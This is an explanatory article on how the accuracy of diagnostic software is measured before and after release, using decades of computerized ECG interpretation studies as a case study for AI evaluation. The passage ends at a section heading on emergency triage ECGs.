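# What decades of diagnostic software show about measuring AI reliability after release

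## How the accuracy of a diagnostic program is measured

Diagnostic software analyzes the output of a medical test and reports whether it finds signs of disease. Hospitals have used some of these programs for decades. The oldest in wide use interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Others mark suspicious places on mammograms, which are breast X-rays used to look for early cancer. Manufacturers test a program before they sell it, and researchers have later studied how well many of these products worked on ordinary patients. Few other kinds of automated judgment have such a long record from both before and after release. This record is useful for considering how well a general-purpose AI model's test scores will predict its performance once people start using it.

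Accuracy figures from before and after release often differ, partly because of the programs and partly because of how people measure accuracy, so this section explains the measurement first.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Take a program that answers yes or no for each person, and suppose that somebody knows who really has the disease. Everyone then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the disease and the program flags them. False negatives (FN) have it and the program clears them. False positives (FP) are healthy people whom the program flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy people whom it clears. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

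- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the disease whom the program flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the disease whom the program clears.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive results that are right.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN), the share of negative results that are right.

PPV and NPV depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease, even though it appears in none of these formulas. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10,000 people take the test.

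| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Flagged (TP) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Cleared (FN) | 500 | 10 |
| People without the disease | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Flagged (FP) | 250 | 495 |
| Cleared (TN) | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| PPV | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| NPV | 90.5% | 99.9% |

The program errs at the same rates in both columns. But when healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, a false alarm for 5% of the healthy comes to 495 people, and they swamp the 90 correct alarms. In general:

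PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Doctors sometimes do the same calculation with odds. They multiply the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the same 15% probability. The percentage of correct answers is much less useful. At 1% prevalence this program is right about 95% of the time, while a program that reported no disease in every patient would be right 99% of the time.

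Most programs compute a score and report a finding when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity always describe a program at a particular threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the probability that the program scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every diseased case scores above every healthy one. AUC is useful for comparing programs, but a clinic has to run its program at one threshold, and a good AUC does not guarantee that the threshold is well chosen.

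The same threshold can also give a different sensitivity in a new group of people. In *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial chest X-ray program on 5,887 people who had come for health checks at three Korean hospitals. At a threshold that had given 95% sensitivity in an internal validation set, the program flagged about 70% of the people with an abnormality. The shortfall arose partly because the researchers counted ten kinds of abnormality, while the developer had built the program to find three.

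### Why sensitivity and specificity change between settings

Developers often test on an enriched test set, which has far more diseased cases than ordinary practice. Otherwise they would have to gather thousands of healthy cases to get a handful of diseased ones. The PPV in an enriched set doesn't apply outside it, because the developer chose the prevalence. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains the general problem. Researchers who sample diseased and healthy people separately, from a population of unknown size, cannot calculate the probability of disease given a test result. They have to take the prevalence from another source and assume that sensitivity and specificity will stay the same.

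Sensitivity and specificity can change with the kinds of diseased and healthy people tested, although introductory texts tend to treat them as stable. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, treats both measures as inherently stable for practical purposes and leaves the exceptions aside as an advanced topic. This is partly right, because sensitivity is calculated only from the diseased and specificity only from the healthy, so the ratio between the two groups doesn't enter into either calculation.

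*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why the same test can be more accurate in one group of people than in another, which is called the spectrum effect. Most diseases come in degrees, and doctors draw a line somewhere along the scale. Every test has some measurement error, but a small error changes the result only for people near the line. A test therefore makes more mistakes in a group with more people near the line, even though the test itself has not changed. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, where some women are only days pregnant.

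Their worked example, with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. A family doctor reads about a new test for bacterial infection with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The study behind those figures compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from the orthopedic clinic. In the doctor's own practice, about 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, which gives a PPV of 78% by the formula above. A second study, in the general population, finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the PPV to 50%. A doctor who correctly adjusts for prevalence but relies on the first study's figures is therefore still far too optimistic.

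The effect does not always inflate both sensitivity and specificity in the test set. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a whole population shifting toward health, sensitivity fell but specificity rose. Both rise when a study pairs clear disease with clear health. The size of this inflation in real studies is uncertain. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 accuracy studies from 31 meta-analyses, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is (TP × TN) / (FP × FN). Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as those of studies that followed an ordinary group of patients, but only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The evidence is firmer for milder shortcuts. Using retrospective data raised the ratio by about 60%, and leaving out some eligible patients raised it by about 50%.

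A 4.9-fold reduction would lower the diagnostic odds ratio of the program in the table from 171 to about 35, which is roughly what a program with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have. At 1% prevalence, the PPV would fall from 15% to about 7%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. The test-set figure can therefore be correct for the patients tested, but it may not hold for a different group.

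### What counts as the truth

So far we have assumed that we know who has the disease. In practice, researchers must choose a reference standard, which they treat as the truth when they score the program, and this choice affects every accuracy figure. The standard might be an expert's reading of the same image, a better scan, a tissue sample, or the patient's health some years later.

Kim and colleagues scored a program's readings of the same X-rays against three different standards. With CT scans as the standard, 618 people had an abnormality and the AUC was 0.77. When they counted only abnormalities that at least one of three radiologists could see on the X-ray, the number fell to 405 people and the AUC rose to 0.84. When they counted only the clearly visible ones, the number fell to 227 and the AUC rose to 0.87. The program's output was the same each time. The AUC was lowest against CT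 because that standard included disease that an X-ray barely shows.

Many developers use the easier standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI programs that look for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 34 of them, the program was judged against a person's reading of the same image, or the study did not make clear where the correct answers came from. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus reading of the same image and 47.9% against a three-dimensional scan whose readers were blinded. The review describes the platform as a family of products, so different versions or patients may account for some of that gap. But a large gap would be expected, because people miss many lesions on X-rays and a program that learns to copy their readings will learn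 to miss them too. In one series of human jaws, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed.

An unreliable reference standard can also make a program look worse than it is. A perfect program could be scored against the human reader in the earlier example, who has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At 1% prevalence, the reader flags 585 people, of whom 90 are ill. The program flags all 100 ill people, but only 90 of them are among the 585 the reader counts as diseased, so its measured sensitivity is 90 / 585, or 15%. At 50% prevalence, its measured sensitivity would be 95%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* works out a correction for such errors, which requires knowing how often experts disagree with one another. The measured score is too high if the program and the reader make the same mistakes, and too low if their mistakes are independent.

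Checking a program's results against the patient's later health avoids relying on a reader, but it requires choosing how long to wait. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* varied the follow-up period from 12 to 48 months. A longer period adds cancers found later, some of which may have been invisible or absent on the day of the test.

Another problem is that, in ordinary practice, doctors do not give everyone the definitive test. They choose patients for it based on earlier results, which is good medicine but, as *Advantages of the nested case-control design* notes, a bad starting point for research. Suppose a clinic follows up all 585 people whom the program flagged in the 1% example and none of the 9,415 whom it cleared. The clinic will learn the PPV exactly. But because the program flagged all 90 of the cases the clinic finds, the clinic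 could conclude that the program's sensitivity is 100%. Its records will not show that the program missed ten other patients.

### The program alone and the doctor with the program

Stand-alone accuracy is the accuracy of the program by itself, and assisted accuracy is the accuracy of a person who uses it. For most diagnostic software, assisted accuracy is what affects patients, and nobody can calculate it from stand-alone accuracy.

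The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic programs as medical devices. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is for manufacturers of computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious places on an image for a clinician to judge. It lists things that can affect the clinician's performance with such a program: whether the marks appear during the first look at the image or after it, the number, size and shape of the marks, and whether the clinician knows which abnormalities the program is meant to mark. In a companion document, the FDA treats stand-alone and clinical performance as separate assessments.

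Radiologists' accuracy with a diagnostic program need not fall between their accuracy without it and the program's own. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested a program that looks for a bowel blockage in children's X-rays. The program alone had 81.7% sensitivity and 81.7% specificity. Three radiologists averaged 49.7% sensitivity and 77.1% specificity without the program, and 47.6% sensitivity and 93% specificity with it. They seem to have accepted its help in ruling the condition out and ignored its help in finding it. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because there were only three readers and one of them accounted for much of the gain.

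*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review of lung-scan programs, reported specificity of 62% to 82% for programs alone and 74% to 97% for radiologists using a program. These ranges come from different studies, so they are not a direct comparison.

### The usual order of evidence

Evidence about a program tends to arrive in a rough order, with the cheap and quick kinds first.

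Measuring a diagnostic program's accuracy starts with an enriched test set. The developer runs the program on selected, stored cases with known answers to find out whether it can tell disease from health at all and to compare versions on identical cases. This test measures stand-alone accuracy on those cases, but it can't show the program's positive predictive value (PPV) in a clinic or what doctors will do with its output. To help reviewers judge such figures, Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, ask them to describe an ideal accuracy trial and then judge the bias in each estimate separately, since one study can contain both sound and unsound figures. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out what researchers should disclose about their data and how they evaluated the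 program.

A reader study measures how accurate doctors are when they use the program. Doctors read stored cases with and without it, and researchers compare the results. The FDA warns that it is hard to make these laboratory conditions resemble a clinic. The readers know they are in a study, disease is usually far more common among the cases than in a normal working day, and no patient will suffer from a wrong answer.

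Before-and-after studies use real patients, comparing a clinic's results before and after it installed the program. They often draw on large numbers of existing records. But clinics change other things too. If the clinic also bought a new scanner or hired two specialists that year, researchers cannot easily tell which change had which effect.

A randomized trial solves that problem by letting chance decide which patients or clinicians get the program. It is the best way to find out whether the program caused a difference, including in patients' health. But the trial may have to be very large, and the FDA notes that very low prevalence can make a field test impractical. By a rough calculation, a trial needs about 200 diseased people in each group to tell 80% sensitivity from 90% reliably. At 1% prevalence, that means 20,000 people per group, or 40,000 in all, while an enriched test set could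 need only a few hundred. A trial also covers only one version of the program, at certain sites, for a limited time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that, under the reporting checklist for AI trials, investigators should state which version of the algorithm their results apply to.

Routine surveillance, or post-deployment monitoring, systematically measures how a program performs once it is in use. It is the only kind of evidence that can reveal a change in performance after the trial ends. But it has no comparison group, and missed cases can go uncounted when nobody checks the program's negative results.

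### Drift

Drift is a change in a program's performance over time. It has three sources.

The inputs can change, as when a hospital buys a scanner that produces slightly different images. The setting can change if different patients arrive, doctors adopt new guidelines, or staff start using the output differently. The software can also change. For CAD programs, the FDA counts new training data, new image processing and altered parameters among the modifications that may matter. A vendor can make any of these changes without the screen looking different to the doctor.

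The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked manufacturers and hospitals how they detect such changes. It acknowledged that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly with stored data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot be expected to predict how the devices will behave in a changing clinic.

A clinic can easily track the share of people the program flags, but that share is hard to interpret. In the 1% example it is 5.85%. It rises to 6.7% if prevalence doubles and to 6.8% if specificity instead falls from 95% to 94%, so the clinic cannot tell from the flags alone whether more of its patients have the disease or the program has become less accurate. A loss of sensitivity is even harder to detect. If the program began to miss 55% of cases instead of 10%, a clinic that tests 1,000 people a month would see about 54 flags instead of 58 or 59, a drop well within normal monthly variation.

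## Electrocardiogram programs from the reference library to the hospital

For a standard electrocardiogram (ECG), a technician attaches ten electrodes to the chest and limbs to pick up the small voltages that reach the skin each time the heart beats. The machine uses these voltages to derive twelve signals, called leads, which give different views of the heart. A normal beat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the electrical signal spreads through the two upper chambers. Next comes a tall spike, the QRS complex, when the signal reaches the lower chambers, which do most of the pumping. A broader bump, the T wave, appears as the lower chambers recover. Doctors check the shape, size and timing of these waves for signs of an abnormal rhythm, an enlarged heart, or a present or past heart attack.

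### How a program reads the tracing

A conventional program has two parts, which Kors (1992), in *Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation*, calls measurement and interpretation. The machine first converts the voltages to numbers, often 500 per second for each lead. The measurement part then removes interference, finds the waves, decides where each one starts and ends, and calculates their heights, their widths and the intervals between them. The interpretation part turns these measurements into a diagnosis, and the machine prints a statement such as "normal sinus rhythm" at the top of the tracing. (Sinus rhythm is the heart's normal rhythm, which a group of cells called the sinus node sets.)

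Developers have built the interpretation part in two ways. In a rule-based program, they turn a cardiologist's reasoning into a decision tree by choosing the measurements that matter, setting a threshold for each, and putting the comparisons in order. A typical rule checks whether the upward part of the QRS complex in a certain lead is taller than 1.5 millivolts, which can be a sign of thickened heart muscle. In a statistical program, they fit a formula to a large set of ECGs with known diagnoses and use it to calculate the probability of each disease. Kors's group in the Netherlands chose rules for its program, MEANS, because it could not collect enough cases with confirmed diagnoses for the statistical method and wanted to be able to explain to cardiologists why the program reached a conclusion.

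Either way, the interpretation depends on the measurements. If the measurement part of the program misses a wave, the interpretation part will apply sound rules to the wrong numbers.

### From central computers to the bedside

The first programs ran on large central computers in Washington, DC. Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist, started work at the Veterans Administration in 1957, and Cesar Caceres began a rival project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) two years later. *The birth of computerized electrocardiography* (Rautaharju, 2007) describes the competition as fierce. Pipberger used three special leads and statistics, while Caceres used the standard twelve leads, one at a time, with the criteria that cardiologists already knew. Just getting an ECG into a computer took a lot of work. Caceres's team had to record it on magnetic tape and then convert the tape to punched cards.

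Neither program lasted, and by 1978 the two handled only a small portion of computer-read ECGs. Cardiologists were uncomfortable with Pipberger's probabilities, which had to add up to 1. Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021) point out in *Automated ECG Interpretation* that a new finding in a later ECG therefore lowered the stated probability of an abnormality the patient already had. Caceres's program failed because it analyzed one lead at a time, which makes it very hard to find the waves reliably. Pipberger's more lasting contribution was his argument that developers should test programs on large libraries of cases whose diagnoses came from evidence other than the ECG.

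Early tests were discouraging. Bailey and colleagues at the NIH compared two programs with staff cardiologists on 1,150 ECGs. One, a 1968 program from the Mayo Clinic, agreed with the cardiologists on 47% of the readings. It disagreed on 31% because of differences in diagnostic criteria and on the other 22% because of program errors. The researchers concluded that neither program was suitable for routine use. In another test, which Macfarlane and Kennedy recount, Bailey's group split each recording into its odd-numbered and even-numbered samples to make two almost identical ECGs. One program interpreted the two copies similarly in only 49.8% of cases, and the other in 79.7%.

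Hospitals adopted the technology anyway as it became smaller and faster. Around 1971, Glasgow Royal Infirmary installed what Macfarlane and Kennedy believe was the first hospital minicomputer system for routine ECG reading. Staff later wheeled recording units around the wards on a trolley, and the analysis took about a minute. Microprocessors then made it possible to put the program inside the ECG machine, though some early machines were about the size of a washing machine. *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis* dates the first such commercial product to 1980. It was the 12SL program from Marquette, a company that General Electric (GE) later took over.

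Computers processed about 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded in the United States in 1983, according to an estimate in *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989). *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018) puts the number of computer interpretations at more than 100 million a year.

### The CSE study

Electrocardiogram (ECG) programs were already common in hospitals before anyone had compared them properly. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the main obstacle was the lack of a common set of reference cases. A European project called Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography (CSE) assembled one. The project's steering committee included people from universities that had developed their own programs, so the check was not wholly independent, but at least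 the correct answers did not come from the ECGs.

Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) reported the main results in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*. They ran nine programs on ECGs from 1,220 people whose diagnoses were based on clinical evidence other than the ECG, and eight cardiologists read the same ECGs. Of these people, 382 were controls without heart disease, 291 had hypertrophy (thickening of the heart muscle), 516 had myocardial infarction (death of heart muscle from lack of blood), and 31 had both conditions.

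| Median result | Nine programs | Eight cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, left ventricular hypertrophy | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Sensitivity, right ventricular hypertrophy | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Sensitivity, anterior (front wall) infarction | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity, inferior (lower wall) infarction | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Controls correctly classified (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Total accuracy, all 1,220 cases | 69.7% | 76.3% |

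The cardiologists did better on every line, although the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists.

The 91.3% is the programs' specificity, so it covers only the 382 controls and leaves out all the patients with heart disease. The paper's abstract introduces it as the percentage of ECGs that the programs classified correctly, which sounds like overall accuracy. The figure that covers everyone is 69.7%. Together, the two figures imply that the programs classified only about 60% of the diseased cases correctly, though this is approximate because medians do not combine exactly.

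About 69% of the people in the CSE library had heart disease. If the same programs had performed equally well in a clinic where only 5% did, their total accuracy would have been about 90%, with no improvement in the software.

Some of the missed disease barely showed on the ECG. A patient with a thickened heart can have a nearly normal ECG, so a program that reports a normal ECG can read the tracing correctly and still be wrong about the patient. For this reason, the ranking of the programs changed with the reference standard. Willems and colleagues also scored the programs against the cardiologists' combined opinion, and Macfarlane and Kennedy report that the rule-based programs came closer to the cardiologists while the statistical ones came closer to the clinical diagnosis. This makes sense, since developers had built the rule-based programs to reason like cardiologists and the statistical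 ones to match patients' diagnoses. According to CORDIS, the CSE participants could not rule out that their study design favored statistical programs, and they recommended adding different degrees of disease severity and more patients with several diseases.

The same effect probably explains some much better figures for MEANS. *Diagnostic interpretation of electrocardiograms* tested the program in a population study. Across five diagnoses, three of which were also in the CSE study, MEANS had a sensitivity of 73.8% to 92.9% and a specificity of 97.5% to 99.8%. The reference standard was cardiologists' reading of the same ECGs, which is an easier standard to meet.

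The most important limit of the CSE library is that it did not test rhythm, which is one of the main things doctors use an ECG for. It tested rigorously, but only for enlargement and infarction. This limit follows from Pipberger's principle. A scan or an autopsy can confirm that a heart is enlarged, but doctors define most rhythm disorders by the ECG itself, so there is usually no independent evidence to check them against.

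Companies nevertheless still often used it to demonstrate the performance of their software as of 2021, according to Macfarlane and Kennedy. A 2003 international standard included a method for testing rhythm interpretation. However, *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia* (De Bie, Martignani and colleagues, 2020) reports that the standard's 2011 replacement dropped the specific methods for testing interpretation and did not suggest a database.

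### Error rates in routine use

Researchers who studied ordinary patients found that the programs were weak at identifying heart rhythm. Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, compared computer readings of 2,112 randomly selected ECGs with those of two experts. The computer had the right rhythm in 88.0% of them. Because 83% of the patients were in sinus rhythm, a program that printed "sinus rhythm" on every tracing would have scored only five points lower.

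The errors were concentrated in the other 359 patients. The computer interpreted 95.0% of sinus rhythms correctly, but only 53.5% of non-sinus rhythms. Shah and Rubin also give a sensitivity of 72% for non-sinus rhythms, presumably because a reading could count as a detection even if it named the wrong abnormal rhythm. The PPV was 59.3%, so about four in ten of the computer's non-sinus readings were wrong. Besides the wrong rhythm, 54% of the misread tracings contained another major error.

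Two years earlier, Kimble Poon, Peter Okin and Paul Kligfield had found a similar overall rate in a study at NewYork-Presbyterian, according to the hospital's summary (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2005). Cardiologists there had to revise 13.2% of the rhythm statements on 4,297 consecutive ECGs. Patients with pacemakers accounted for nearly half of the revisions, although they were 8% of the sample. Among the other patients, the revision rate was 7.8%.

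Later studies have produced both much lower and much higher figures. In *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (2021), Katoh, Yashima and colleagues found an inappropriate computer diagnosis in about 2% of ECGs from Japanese health checks. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025), Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues found that one device in Poland had misread about 39% of ECGs. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025), Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues found that doctors at a Los Angeles hospital had edited 31% of the computer's reports.

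| Study | ECGs | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewYork-Presbyterian, 2005 | 4,297 consecutive, one hospital | Rhythm statement that cardiologists revised | 13.2% |
| Shah and Rubin, 2007 | 2,112 chosen at random | Wrong rhythm | 12.0% |
| Katoh and colleagues, 2021 | 50,000 consecutive, health checks | Diagnosis that over-reading doctors judged inappropriate | 2.2% |
| Kraik and colleagues, 2025 | 526 adults with heart complaints | Any missed or false abnormality | 39.5% |
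| Chiu and colleagues, 2025 | 159,630 from one hospital, 2011–2023 | Any change to the wording of the report | 31.3% |

We should not read the last column from top to bottom as evidence that the programs became about six times as reliable by 2021 and then suddenly got much worse.

For one thing, the patients were different. Most people at a health check have a normal heart, and the programs read normal hearts well. Among the people with symptoms whom Kraik and colleagues studied, the device misread 46% of the ECGs of those aged 60 or over and 32% of those of younger people. Grauer and colleagues noted in 1989 that the same experts could reach dramatically different conclusions about the same program when they evaluated it in different places. The kind of error also varies with the setting. Katoh and colleagues found that most mistakes about atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm,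 were false alarms at health checks, while in a heart clinic the programs more often overlooked it.

The definitions of error differ just as much. Poon's team counted only mistakes about rhythm. The Polish team counted any error about rhythm, conduction, blood supply, chamber size or a few other features, so each reading could be wrong in many more ways. That team reports 208 misread ECGs but breaks down only 193, so the 39% is best treated as approximate. The Los Angeles study counted rephrasing a sentence the same as deleting a false diagnosis of a heart attack. An unedited report could still be wrong, since the doctor may have missed the program's mistake.

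Finally, these were different programs, from different manufacturers and years. The Los Angeles figures come closest to a real trend because the hospital used successive versions of one product, GE's 12SL. Doctors there edited 42% of reports in 2011–2012 and 18% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest better software as a reason, which is plausible, but the rate did not fall steadily and reached 48% in 2015–2016. The researchers also had to leave out ECGs that no doctor had reviewed, and they took only a sample from the eight busiest readers. Edits could also have fallen because doctors were checking less carefully, and the edit rate alone is not enough to tell that apart from better software.

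To compare programs fairly, researchers have to run them on the same ECGs. De Bie and colleagues did this with seven programs and 2,123 ECGs, nearly all of them consecutive recordings from hospitals and acute-care centers in three countries. Manufacturers do not make their programs available for such comparisons, so the team converted stored ECGs back into voltages and played them into seven ECG machines. Cardiologists reviewed the cases where the programs disagreed. The results call for some caution because the lead author worked for the maker of one of the programs, although the paper identifies the programs in its results only by letter.

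The programs missed 7.5% to 12.0% of non-sinus rhythms and raised false alarms in 2.1% to 5.5% of patients with sinus rhythm. These results are much better than Shah and Rubin's, but De Bie and colleagues excluded patients with pacemakers and did not require a program to name the exact rhythm. Most programs also did well on atrial fibrillation and the related atrial flutter.

The programs were much worse on the remaining abnormal rhythms, missing between 30.5% and 55.9%. The program that missed the fewest also had the most false alarms, at 3.0%. Only 59 of the 2,123 patients had one of these rhythms, so that program would have reported about 41 of them correctly and raised about 62 false alarms. Its PPV was therefore about 40%. The trade-off between misses and false alarms explains some of the differences between programs, but not all of them. One program had both the highest miss rate and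 the highest false-alarm rate for non-sinus rhythms, and a different threshold would not have made it as good as the others.

### Why the programs make mistakes

Katoh and colleagues identify the P wave as a primary cause of errors. It is small and sometimes almost flat, and even experts can have trouble finding it. Yet many rhythm diagnoses depend on it, because it shows what the heart's upper chambers are doing. In atrial fibrillation, the P waves disappear and the baseline ripples irregularly. If a program mistakes some ripples for P waves, it can report a normal rhythm or a different disorder.

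In another condition, complete heart block, the signal from the upper chambers does not reach the lower ones, so the two beat independently. To recognize it, a program must find every P wave and check that none has a fixed relation to the QRS complexes. Katoh and colleagues describe a 50-year-old woman who went to her family doctor with dizziness and a pulse of 35. The machine reported a much milder form of block, but she later needed a pacemaker.

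Extra beats cause errors by disturbing the heart's timing. A premature beat is often followed by a pause, and in one of the Polish cases the device correctly reported the premature beats but labeled the pause a failure of the heart's conduction system. Frequent extra beats can also make a basically normal rhythm irregular enough for a program to report atrial fibrillation.

Pacemakers are hard for programs to detect because the electrical pulse of a modern one is very small and brief compared with the heart's own signal. A paced beat starts in an unusual place and spreads in an unusual way, so a program that misses the pulse reports a disease that would produce a similar shape. Kraik and colleagues show an 85-year-old man's paced rhythm that the device reported as atrial flutter with a conduction block. Kligfield said in 2005 that the manufacturer was redesigning its hardware and software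 to detect pacemakers better. In the Los Angeles records, which start six years later, the term "electronic ventricular pacemaker" still appeared in 446 computer reports before the doctors' review and in 2,036 afterward.

Other errors arise before the program analyzes the signal. Trembling muscles add noise, and a technician can misplace the electrodes. Smulyan argues that the computer cannot be blamed for these errors. That is fair when judging the software, but a hospital measuring how often its printouts are wrong has to count them.

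Developers also accept some errors on purpose. Katoh and colleagues suspect that manufacturers sometimes make their criteria broad for fear of missing something serious. False reports of infarction were the most common error in the Japanese health checks, at 29% of the total. One healthy 37-year-old man had an ECG for a new job, and the machine printed "acute myocardial infarction". In Los Angeles, doctors deleted "anterior infarct" from 45% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32%. If all these deletions were right, the PPV of the two statements was about 55% and 68%. The CSE study's sensitivities for infarction do not measure how often such statements are wrong.

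Outsiders often cannot find out why a particular reading went wrong, because manufacturers do not publish the details of their algorithms.

### How well doctors read ECGs

These error rates look less bad beside those of doctors, who also misread many ECGs. In a meta-analysis of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, pooled accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practicing physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology trainees. Training helped, but median accuracy afterward was still only 67%. The computer's 88% in Shah and Rubin's study does not show that it reads ECGs better than cardiologists, because the ECGs and the scoring differed from those in the meta-analysis. In the CSE study, where both read the same cases, the cardiologists were more accurate.

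Experts also disagree with one another, which matters because most of the field studies used experts as the reference standard. Grauer and colleagues gave 115 hospital ECGs to two expert readers, who agreed completely on 22% of them and disagreed on three or more findings in 29%. Most of the disagreements were about terms and criteria and had little clinical importance. But De Bie and colleagues asked three experienced cardiologists the more practical question of which ECGs needed a doctor's immediate attention because of a possible heart attack. One flagged about twice as many as another. The most and the least cautious of the three worked in the same department.

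*Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms (2003)*, a review of studies published up to 2002, concluded that both doctors and programs often made mistakes, but that these mistakes rarely harmed patients. So an error rate of 12%, or even 39%, does not mean that the same share of patients received bad care. Many errors involve details that would not change the treatment, and a doctor usually has information about the patient that the program lacks.

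The programs also have strengths. They do not get tired, and an ordinary computer can now analyze about 50 ECGs per second. In *Computerized ECG Interpretation Software*, a Mayo Clinic podcast, a developer explains that most people look at two and a half seconds of each lead, while the computer analyzes all ten seconds of every lead at once.

The programs are best at recognizing ordinary tracings. All seven programs in De Bie and colleagues' study agreed on sinus rhythm in 1,645 ECGs, and reviewers who checked 141 of these found no mistakes. Smulyan likewise writes that the programs read most normal ECGs accurately and save doctors time. Doctors would save much more time if they could skip the ECGs that the computer classifies as normal, but the evidence for doing so is weaker. The Institute of Health Economics' *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms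 for routine examinations* found that the best programs may be as accurate as people at identifying normal ECGs, but it found no conclusive evidence that they could replace a skilled reader in an outpatient clinic.

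## The dispute over electrocardiograms that the computer calls normal

When someone comes to an emergency department with chest pain, a nurse or technician usually records an ECG before a doctor sees the patient. The American Heart Association recommends that this be done within 10 minutes of arrival and that a clinician check the tracing immediately. That clinician is often treating someone else, and most tracings show no emergency. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, put the number of US emergency visits for chest pain without an injury at more than nine million a year. At their own hospital in Massachusetts, the computer classifies about 40% of these triage ECGs as normal or nearly so. They suggest that a doctor could wait to review those until seeing the patient. Other emergency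 doctors reply that this would leave some people with a blocked artery in the waiting room.

### Two definitions of a heart attack

A heart attack usually starts when a clot blocks a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle with blood. Doctors can reopen the artery by threading a thin tube into it in a catheterization laboratory, but how soon they do this depends largely on the ECG. They look at the ST segment, the short and normally flat stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. If it is elevated enough in two neighboring leads, the patient has an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) and needs the procedure at once. For other heart attacks, called non-STEMI (NSTEMI), guidelines generally recommend examining the arteries within 24 hours, according to *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*.

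ST elevation is only an indirect sign of a blocked artery. The same paper puts the sensitivity of the STEMI criteria for a blockage at just above 40%, with a specificity above 95%. More than a quarter of NSTEMI patients have a fully blocked artery. In a meta-analysis that *From STEMI to occlusion MI* describes, these patients died at nearly twice the rate of NSTEMI patients whose artery was open. Some doctors therefore prefer to classify heart attacks by whether the artery is blocked. They define an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) as a heart attack with a completely or almost completely blocked artery, whatever the ECG looks like.

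When a program reports a normal ECG and a cardiologist sees no STEMI on it, they have applied much the same rule to the same tracing, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether a coronary artery is blocked. An angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries with dye in them, is better evidence.

An angiogram is not a perfect reference standard either, since a clot can dissolve beforehand. Researchers therefore accept other signs of a recent blockage, such as a very high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. They differ on which signs they accept, and *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 review, calls the lack of a standard definition a major limitation.

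### The studies that support waiting

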